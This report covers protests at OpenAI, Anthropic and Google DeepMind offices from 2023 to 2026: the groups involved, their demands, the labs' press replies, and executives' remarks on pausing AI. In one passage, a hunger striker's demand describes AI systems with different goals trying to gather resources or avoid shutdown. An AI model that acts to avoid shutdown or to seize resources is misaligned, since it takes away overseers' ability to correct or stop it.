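# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff and executives responded to protesters at their offices

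## The protests and what they asked of the labs

Since 2023, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have protested at the offices of the companies building it, usually OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have picketed, marched, chained a door shut, sat down in lobbies and gone without food for weeks. Chief executives, press officers, engineers arriving for work, security guards and police have all had to decide how to respond.

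These three companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is based in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. Its chief executive is Sam Altman. Anthropic makes Claude and is based on Howard Street in the same city. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI executives. It has the strongest reputation of the three for taking safety seriously. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering ever, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind is the AI research lab of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis runs it from London, and it has an office in San Francisco.

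Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside Anthropic in 2025, used this against the company, saying it was building "technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk".

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The group seeks a pause in frontier AI development and uses only lawful protest and lobbying. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

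Stop AI grew out of a dispute over tactics. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had taken part in PauseAI, but they wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men launched Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Reichstadter may still have ties to the group, since police arrested him and others at Anthropic in November 2026, at a protest where Stop AI members held signs.

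A third campaign, Stop the AI Race, organises marches with a single demand for chief executives. Its organisers include Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind in 2025.

The protesters became a more mixed group during 2026. Thirteen groups joined the campaign's July march, and *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Climate organisations, students and community groups then began holding their own office protests. They were at least as worried about jobs, drinking water, elections and pension money as about extinction, so a lab that responded only with its views on extinction would have failed to address most of their concerns.

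### From pickets to lobbies

The first pickets were conventional. According to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, PauseAI and a group called No AGI stood outside OpenAI in February 2024 to oppose its Pentagon contracts and its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Stop AI blocked an OpenAI entrance twice and the road outside another office once that autumn, according to the dates in its announcement of its founders' trial.

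On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, according to trial evidence summarised by the SF District Attorney. Police arrested three of the five people at the entrance and then cut the chain with bolt cutters, according to the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress in *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* (2025). Reichstadter thought the blockades had worked, saying they had "gotten attention around the world" (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*).

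His next protest, a hunger strike outside Anthropic, was legal. He set up a folding chair there on 1 September 2025 and took only water, vitamins and electrolytes for about 30 days. Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after seven days, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet fasted for 16 days, according to Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development*. That source gets Reichstadter's age wrong by a decade, but there is no obvious reason for it to be wrong about the length of Sheremet's fast.

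The marches of 2026 brought more people, though never very many:

- **London, 28 February.** In its press release PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the event the largest protest ever on AI alone. PauseAI UK later wrote of around 300, in *One year of PauseAI UK*.
- **San Francisco, 21 March.** The event page of Stop The AI Race (2026) records 189 people as having gone. A local television report, Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens".
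- **San Francisco, 11 July.** This march passed the offices of all three labs. Trazzi had expected about 200 people. There were "hundreds" according to Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and "low hundreds" according to a writer who marched, Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*.

In August protesters moved indoors. More than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, and after two hours police arrested 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). October's rally at OpenAI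 was calmer, with about two dozen people holding signs. It was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*).

Anthropic's share sale made it the main target in November. On the 9th, about a dozen people entered the lobby of its New York office, and five stayed until police arrested them. The photographer Greg Pak recorded the protest in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (2026). On the 19th, the first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered at the San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

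Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike at the same building (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). Callender was on his tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) covered him on 2 December, and by 5 December no outlet had reported an end to the fast.

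| Date | Place | Group and size | Tactic | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | PauseAI | Its first protest | Halt to "dangerous frontier AI" | Goldman |
| Feb–Oct 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI and No AGI, then Stop AI | Picket, then blocked entrance and road | End to AGI work and Pentagon contracts (February) | Longterm Wiki; Stop AI |
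| 22 Feb 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI; five at the entrance | Chained front door; three arrests | Closure of OpenAI; permanent ban on AGI | SF District Attorney; Golden Gate Xpress |
| From 1 Sept 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter | Fast of about 30 days | Meeting with Amodei; immediate halt | The SF Standard |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi; Denys Sheremet | Fasts of 7 and 16 days | Conditional pause | The SF Standard; Eulerpool |
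| 28 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others; about 300 | March | Chief executives to back a pause | PauseAI |
| 21 Mar 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race; up to about 190 | March | Conditional pause | Stop The AI Race; Campbell |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and allies; low hundreds | March | Conditional pause | Hunter; Sloan |
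| 10 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT; over 30 | Two-hour lobby occupation; 13 arrests | Politicians to "Dump Big Tech" | Wilkins |
| 14 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Bellevue | National campaign against AI expansion | Costumed protest in lobby | End to AI expansion | Bishop |
| 20 Oct 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable; about two dozen | Rally | Freeze on AI development; federal rules | KQED |
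| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, New York | Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change, Planet Over Profit; two or three dozen | Lobby sit-in; five arrests | Stop the share sale | Pak |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others; over 100 | Rally and blocked doors; about four arrests | Ban on AI that builds its own successors | KQED; Pho |
| From 23 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Elliot Callender; briefly Sky Parker | Fast, in its tenth day on 2 Dec | Same ban, or any of eight conditions | TechSpot; Pho |

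### A reply, a conditional pause or a halt

How a company can respond to protesters depends on what they want from it. The smallest request was for a conversation. On the first day of his fast, Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in the lobby, asking for a meeting, and he told The SF Standard that he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed to one. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives. A chief executive can grant such a meeting in an afternoon without changing anything the company does, though agreeing to it might encourage other people to fast for the same purpose.

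A conditional pause is a pledge to stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers stop too. Trazzi asked Hassabis for this pledge in 2025, and the San Francisco marches of March and July 2026 asked other chief executives for it. Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but he joined the July march because it had an actual objective that the companies "could conceivably" meet. The wording varied slightly. The July version required the other labs to stop "credibly", and Trazzi's own summary added China to the condition. In its call for the London march, PauseAI wanted independent auditors to monitor every company and country under an international treaty.

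The pledge requires almost no immediate change from a lab, which can keep training as before until the condition is met. This makes the pledge easy to ask for, but also easy for a lab to grant only in part. Trazzi warned that a chief executive who "expects" the company would pause has not yet made a commitment. He hoped that all the labs would agree first and that enforcement would follow.

Some protesters demanded an immediate halt. At the chained door in February 2025, Stop AI wanted OpenAI shut down, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Reichstadter called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and to use the company's resources to end the race through international negotiations. The SF Standard said he wanted a halt only if other companies also paused, but that was Trazzi's position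 and does not fit Reichstadter's quotes in the same article. A lab could accept Trazzi's terms and keep working, but it would have to stop being a frontier lab to meet Reichstadter's.

In November 2026, protesters made the narrower demand that Anthropic and its rivals give up recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. A lab could in principle agree to that and keep selling its existing models.

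Callender named eight conditions and promised to leave if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet two of them by itself. The easiest was to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, with an explanation of why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The other was to stop all AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Two more depended on governments, and required either a ratified treaty or executive action against RSI by California or Washington. The last four did not depend on the company's decisions, and included his own health and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours.

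At several protests in the table, the protesters made no demand that the labs could easily meet. The students in Washington, whose signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", were addressing politicians. Irreplaceable wanted Congress to act. For another march, Trazzi invited lab employees to walk with him to San Francisco's City Hall and call on the mayor to declare an AI emergency.

### Why Anthropic

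OpenAI was an obvious target because it made ChatGPT and, by 2026, the students were accusing it of buying political influence. Hassabis had already said he would be open to a conditional pause, so the organisers of the March 2026 march left out Google DeepMind and walked to Elon Musk's company xAI instead.

While Reichstadter was fasting outside Anthropic, one supporter conceded in an online discussion that it was the more safety-conscious company, but argued that this was a reason to protest there. Many of its employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more arguments inside the building than he would elsewhere. The supporter believed that such employees had already been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models (the other was Amazon, an investor). The supporter also argued that Amodei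 had talked about the risks so publicly that he would look inconsistent if his company treated a striker badly. To the supporter, a meeting with the leadership also seemed more likely than at OpenAI, where Stop AI's blockades had already caused trouble and guards might have removed a striker sooner. Reichstadter was thinking of the staff too. He told Sheremet the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

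By 2026 the protesters had grievances as well as hopes. Stop the AI Race accused Anthropic of having "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, a change it dated to February 2026. The share sale also gave groups that weren't appealing to the staff's conscience a reason to protest.

Not everyone concerned about AI risk thought the choice was sensible. A commenter in the forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* was sure that a fast could not force the company to do anything, and expected it to draw notice mainly from people who already agreed. The commenter added that Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting the problem. The fast spread to London within days, which was more than the commenter had predicted, but Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, was already worried about AI risk.

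## Press statements and refusals to comment

Reporters covering the protests often asked the company involved for comment but usually published without one. Google DeepMind's press office made statements about two protests in 2025. In the articles covered here, OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment to reporters on the protests themselves, although OpenAI defended the Pentagon contract that one crowd was protesting.

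### What a missing reply can mean

Reporters have several stock phrases for a missing reply, and the differences between them matter.

"Did not immediately respond" means that the reporter asked for comment and had no answer when the article came out, after a wait that may have been a few days or less than an hour. Davis used the phrase about Anthropic and Elliot Callender's hunger strike in a Gizmodo article published at 8:08 a.m. San Francisco time on 27 November 2026, the day after Thanksgiving. Many of the people who might have replied were probably on holiday or not yet at work, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to comment.

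Anthropic and DeepMind "did not immediately respond" to Business Insider on 8 September 2025, according to its article *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025). Guido Reichstadter had then been fasting for a week and Michaël Trazzi for three days. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Verge that month either. DeepMind did give The Verge a statement, so its lack of an immediate response to Business Insider did not mean it was refusing to discuss the fast.

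"Declined to comment" is stronger than "did not respond", because it means that someone received the question and chose not to answer it. KQED sought comment for an article in December 2025, after police arrested Reichstadter for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI. The company did not respond, and Gabriel Bronshteyn, a lawyer for Sam Altman, declined to comment. Stop AI's defence team had served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage the month before, and his lawyers were trying to have it thrown out. A lawyer in such a dispute has an ordinary reason to say nothing, so the refusal reveals little about what Altman thought of the protesters.

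Some articles leave it unclear whether reporters asked the company for comment. Two weeks into Reichstadter's fast, The SF Standard wrote that Anthropic "has not publicly responded to the protest". After Stop AI chained OpenAI's door in February 2025, Fox LA wrote that the company "has yet to comment". Fox LA listed its sources as interviews and earlier reporting by the television station KTVU, Stop AI and the San Francisco Chronicle, and did not list OpenAI. KQED noted that the blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed.

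A company that issues a general statement has responded, and reporters can quote it, but the statement may have little to do with what the protesters asked. If the same words would fit just as well in an article about a different protest, the company has said very little about this one.

### Comments on other subjects

OpenAI has a long record of not replying to press questions about protests. In May 2024, about a dozen people rallied outside its headquarters for a pause in developing the next generation of AI, a week before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul. Some of their signs urged OpenAI's engineers to quit. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment. The company was presenting a new version of its chatbot by livestream that day, so its press staff may have been busy.

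Two outlets reported different responses from OpenAI to the protest of 3 March 2026, when about three dozen people gathered outside its headquarters to oppose its new contract with the Pentagon. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Local News Matters (2026) quoted an OpenAI statement saying that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" and that governments and AI labs would have to work closely together.

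The statement defended the contract but didn't mention the protesters or address their main fear, that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's technology for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, OpenAI had said that the contract ruled out both uses, and the day before the protest it announced that it had amended the contract to add safeguards. Niki Dupuis, a protester, told Local News Matters that she had seen nothing to convince her that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

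OpenAI was talking publicly about the protesters' main subject but ignored at least one request to comment on the protest. It said less about the other concerns people brought to the protest. Platformer heard complaints about job losses, the environment and the power of billionaires, and the computer scientist David Krueger told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody".

OpenAI's press office can comment quickly when it wants to. After someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in April 2026, a spokesperson thanked the police and the city while the investigation was still under way, according to Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. But a company has reason to treat an attack as more urgent than a picket.

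In November 2026, reporters covering the protests at Anthropic turned to documents the company had written for investors. Pho, covering the arrests on the first day of trading, quoted the company's warning that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper guardrails. Davis cited its disclosure that it had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. These passages deal with the same dangers as the protesters' signs, and they are more candid than most press statements because a company selling shares has to tell buyers what could go wrong. But Anthropic wrote them before Callender began his fast, so they weren't a reply to him. Securities rules may have limited what the company could say to reporters around the sale.

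### DeepMind and its testing promises

DeepMind's first statement concerned a protest with unusually specific demands. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about testing AI models and being open about the process, at the Seoul summit in 2024. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a report on safety testing. A month later it published a model card, a short document describing the model, that covered some internal tests and no external ones. PauseAI (2025) called the card "barebones" and said that Google refused to answer when Fortune asked whether any government had been involved in the testing.

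On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office. It had three demands:

1. Google should count a model as "deployed" once the public can use it. The first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a preview, and a narrower definition might let a company put off its safety report until the preview ended.
2. It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
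3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that test the model, and say exactly when they do so.

Four days later, the Islington Tribune printed DeepMind's reply in Loubser's article *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. The spokesperson began by saying that the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", a commitment that meets none of the three demands.

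DeepMind then addressed the subject of the protest more directly, saying it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. But PauseAI had asked for a timetable, and this promise doesn't provide one. If anything, it leaves DeepMind free to decide later when each report comes out.

Finally, the spokesperson said that DeepMind would continue to provide information supporting "the responsible use of our AI models". Information about using a model is different from information about who tested it before release. The word "continue" also implies that DeepMind was already providing what it should, which PauseAI disputed. The company did not say whether it had broken its promises, what it meant by deployment or who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

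Google DeepMind said more eight weeks later, when British lawmakers made much the same complaint in a letter released by PauseAI's British branch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checked DeepMind's models for safety, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

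That partly met the third demand, because DeepMind had now named a government agency. It still gave Fortune no dates. The dates mattered because DeepMind had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, so the institute's checks could not have influenced the decision to release it.

PauseAI seems to have got a better answer by working through Parliament than by protesting at DeepMind's office, and DeepMind could probably have named the institute in July if the institute had tested the model by then. It is less clear whether DeepMind answers lawmakers and brushes off protesters. The sequence fits that reading, but the company also had two more months to prepare an answer, and Fortune is a much larger outlet than a local London newspaper.

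### DeepMind's statement on the hunger strike

DeepMind's statement to The Verge in September 2025 was more general. Amanda Carl Pratt, the company's communications director, said that people have differing views about AI, that the technology can bring great benefits, and that safety is a priority for the company.

Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis only to publicly pledge a conditional pause, so a press statement that Hassabis approved could have given Trazzi what he wanted.

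By saying that views differ, DeepMind courteously and accurately treated the strikers as people with an opinion about AI, but it did not address the reason Trazzi gave for his opinion. According to The SF Standard, he had written that experts were warning that the race to AGI put people's lives at risk. The answer left unclear whether DeepMind thought those experts were wrong, or agreed with them and considered the risk worth taking.

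The strikers could accept that AI brings benefits and still want the labs to stop building more powerful systems. Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic, told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems" that were less dangerous. To answer him, a company would have to explain why the benefits require frontier models. DeepMind may well have good arguments for this, such as that more capable models will be better at science, but its statement did not include them.

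The statement came closest to the strikers' main concern in its remarks on safety. These would be a reasonable reply to someone who accused DeepMind of not caring about safety, but Trazzi believed the stakes were too high to continue even with technical guardrails. A company can work hard on safety and still take part in the race he wanted to end. The statement also left out what DeepMind would do if its competitors stopped, which was the only thing he had asked Hassabis to say.

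The Verge also asked why Hassabis had not answered the strikers' letter, and Google declined to say. This refusal is more informative than the lack of a reply to Business Insider earlier in the month, because Google's press staff now knew about the letter, if only from The Verge's question, and chose not to explain why it had gone unanswered. It is unclear whether Hassabis had read the letter.

### Whether the silence was a policy

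The table shows what reporters asked, where they made it known, and what they got.

| Protest | Outlet or reporter | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | KQED | Request for comment | None |
| OpenAI, 22 Feb 2025 | Fox LA | Unclear whether it asked | "Has yet to comment" |
| DeepMind, 30 June 2025 | Loubser | Not stated | Statement on safety, testing and reporting |
| Anthropic and DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Business Insider | Request for comment | None immediately from either |
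| Anthropic, Sept 2025 | The SF Standard | Unclear whether it asked | "Has not publicly responded" |
| Anthropic, Sept 2025 | The Verge | Request for comment | None immediately |
| DeepMind, Sept 2025 | The Verge | Comment on the fast; why Hassabis had not answered the letter | General statement; declined to explain |
| OpenAI, Dec 2025 | KQED | Requests for comment | None from OpenAI; Altman's lawyer declined |
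| OpenAI, 3 Mar 2026 | Platformer | Request for comment | None |
| OpenAI, 3 Mar 2026 | Local News Matters | Not stated | Statement on the Pentagon contract |
| OpenAI, 14 Aug 2026 | GeekWire | Request for comment on the Bellevue protest | None reported at publication |
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | Davis | Request for comment on the fast | None immediately |

One unanswered request for comment doesn't show that a company has a policy of silence. The reporter may have written late in the day or to the wrong person, or the company may have answered after publication. DeepMind's record of responding to the press, for example, changed quickly in September 2025.

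OpenAI gave no comment to KQED in 2024 or 2025, or to Platformer in 2026, and neither outlet qualified this with the word "immediately". One request might go astray, but it seems unlikely that all of these did. OpenAI may have had a rule against commenting on protests, or its press staff may have judged each one too small to bother with. Outsiders can't tell which from the lack of comment alone.

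The case against Anthropic is weaker. Business Insider, The Verge and Gizmodo all asked it about hunger strikes and reported only that it did not respond immediately. A press office might be especially cautious about hunger strikes, since a careless sentence could upset someone already in physical danger. Anthropic's silence about them is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer questions about a march.

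## How chief executives answered the protesters' demands

By the end of 2026, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had all said publicly that AI development might need to slow down. This was the protesters' main subject, but there is no public sign that any of the three replied to the people outside his offices, and they seem to have said almost nothing about the protests.

### The two letters of September 2025

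Guido Reichstadter's letter asked Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, according to TechSpot. Reichstadter left it with a security guard, so it may never have reached Amodei. But Business Insider and The Verge both asked Anthropic about his fast that month, so at least the company's press staff could have learned of his demand.

Michaël Trazzi posted his letter on X on 9 September, the fifth day of his fast, and addressed it to Hassabis's account. He also wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed it on, adding, "We can assume he's now read it" (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*). That was a reasonable guess, but DeepMind doesn't seem to have confirmed that Hassabis had read the letter.

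The letter asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its major Western and Chinese rivals all stopped too. Trazzi told Waite he had looked for a request that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He complained that many people had misread the request as a demand to stop AI development the next day.

Neither protester had received a reply when The Verge reported on the fasts in mid-September, and Google declined to explain why Hassabis had not responded. Reichstadter ended his fast without a reported meeting with Amodei.

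Hassabis probably never replied to Trazzi. In January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the fast, which he offered as his best explanation for it. His announcement, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), mentioned the press coverage and support from DeepMind employees, but no reply from Hassabis. Trazzi was defending the fast against a sceptic, so he would have had good reason to mention a reply.

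There is less evidence about Reichstadter's letter. Amodei may have answered it privately, but Reichstadter wanted attention for his cause and would probably have publicised a reply.

### What Hassabis said at Davos

Four months after the fasts, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis a question very close to Trazzi's in an interview at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. The writer Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it.

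Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause, "to give regulation time to catch up" and let society adjust.

"I think so," Hassabis said, adding that he had always hoped the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He suggested an international body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where leading researchers would take the last steps towards AGI together with scientific rigour and involve philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

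| | What Trazzi asked for | What Hassabis said |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | All other major AI companies in the West and China halt | All other big AI companies are willing to pause, and the whole world agrees on at least minimum standards |
| Action | DeepMind halts work on frontier models | A pause on bigger models while regulation and society catch up |
| Commitment | A statement that DeepMind would do this | "I think so", when asked if he would advocate it |
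| Audience | The public | The public, through a Bloomberg interview |

The conditions are similar, and Hassabis gave his answer in public, as Trazzi had wanted. The main difference is that Hassabis said he would probably argue for a pause, while Trazzi wanted him to say that DeepMind would take part in one. An executive can sincerely favour a pause and still keep the company working while governments argue over the terms. Hassabis may also have been unable to promise more, because Alphabet owns DeepMind and would presumably have had to approve a decision to stop building frontier models.

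Wright was unimpressed by the answer, which he thought was easy to give because nobody expected all the other companies to agree to a pause any time soon. This is true, but it also applies to the pledge Trazzi asked for, which he had deliberately chosen so that Hassabis could accept it. An easy promise may still have some value if every lab makes it, because no lab could then say that its rivals would refuse to stop.

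The protesters claimed Hassabis's remark as an answer. On its page for the March 2026 march, Stop The AI Race recalled the September 2025 request, reported that Hassabis was now "open to it", and added, "Public pressure works." The organisers accurately described his remark as a first step.

The organisers' claim that pressure produced Hassabis's answer is harder to support. Chang's question, as Wright quoted it, did not mention the hunger strikes. Hassabis's view also seems to be older than the strikes. He has said he refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because a pause would need the whole world, including China. The hunger strikes may have made an interviewer more likely to raise the subject, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The organisers treated the matter as settled only briefly, leaving DeepMind out of the march in March but taking the same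 demand to Google's office in July.

That summer Hassabis published a more detailed proposal. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor. If major risks emerged, the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown". This is more practical than his answer at Davos because an institution would decide when something is wrong. But the labs would slow down only after someone had found a major risk, whereas Trazzi wanted them to stop as soon as they had all agreed to.

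Hassabis then gave up much of his power to carry out any such promise. On 5 August 2026 he moved from chief executive to chairman, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis told staff he wanted time for the "big picture". Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, but a Google spokesperson disputed this.

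There is no sign that Hassabis has withdrawn what he said at Davos, or that Kavukcuoglu has taken a position on it. Protesters who want a pledge that binds DeepMind should now probably ask Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, and Hassabis's support would mainly help persuade those two executives.

### Amodei's essays on slowing down

Amodei was at Davos too, where he and Hassabis appeared together in a session the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei told an audience there that if coordination were possible he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. Only "right now" is a direct quotation, and the organisers had an interest in making him sound as if he already agreed with them. They also quoted his reason for not slowing down, which was that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. In March they asked him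 to commit publicly to stopping if everyone else did, and there is no sign that he answered.

Amodei's public position changed during the year. In July he signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). By September he thought a slowdown was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer.

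Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on 30 November, the eighth day of Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In it, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. He described this as a small first step towards the speed limit, according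 to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

#### Whether the fast influenced the delay

Callender's protest probably had little influence on the announcement, although the announcement came during the protest and was about the same danger. He began posting about his fast on 23 November, and Anthropic had planned to start the training run at some point that month. Companies prepare for large training runs well in advance, so Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before he arrived. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently", but he had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

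Other events fit the timing about as well. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noticed that the delay would end close to when a new Congress took its seats. The timing alone is therefore no more reason to credit Callender than to credit the share sale or the elections.

Amodei described the delay as a voluntary move to a higher standard and said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted it. Even if this is accurate, protesters, employees, investors or politicians may have influenced the decision. An account from someone who took part in the decision would be much better evidence of what influenced it, especially if it showed that Anthropic decided after 23 November.

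Protesters had been outside Anthropic's offices on and off since September 2025, and they may also have gradually helped make slowing down a normal thing to discuss inside the company. The date of one essay isn't enough to tell whether they did.

Amodei's announcement met none of Callender's conditions. Anthropic had not put a warning on its products, and it was far from ending all AI research and spending most of its money lobbying for a treaty. The 14-day wait came closest to his main demand, "stop doing RSI", but it only delays using a new model to improve later ones. Callender was still fasting when Pho wrote about him two days later.

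Some people who shared his worries doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would be egregious, and that somebody inside would expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. The reassignment makes the announcement look more serious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was replying to the protesters.

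#### Did he mention the protesters?

Amodei explains his objection to a pause in the essay's introduction but does not mention the protesters demanding one outside his office. He comes closest in a remark about people who ask whether AI's benefits are worth the risks, or who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks they are looking at the problem in the wrong way, because developers can change the odds.

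In September he had acknowledged some of Anthropic's critics, writing that its safety work had led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (trying to shape the rules in its own favour). Most of these complaints come from people who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger, whereas the protesters outside its offices think it is doing far too little.

Lotz didn't mention the protesters in her report on the November essay either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the essay section by section in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and none of his headings is about the protesters.

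#### An answer to Reichstadter's question

Reichstadter had asked Amodei what gave him the right to endanger other people, and Amodei's November essay, 14 months later, contains something like an answer. Amodei argued that the size of the danger depends on how companies build AI. He said a careful company can develop and publish better safety methods, which its rivals will copy, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He believed that Anthropic could in this way make the total risk lower than if it did not exist.

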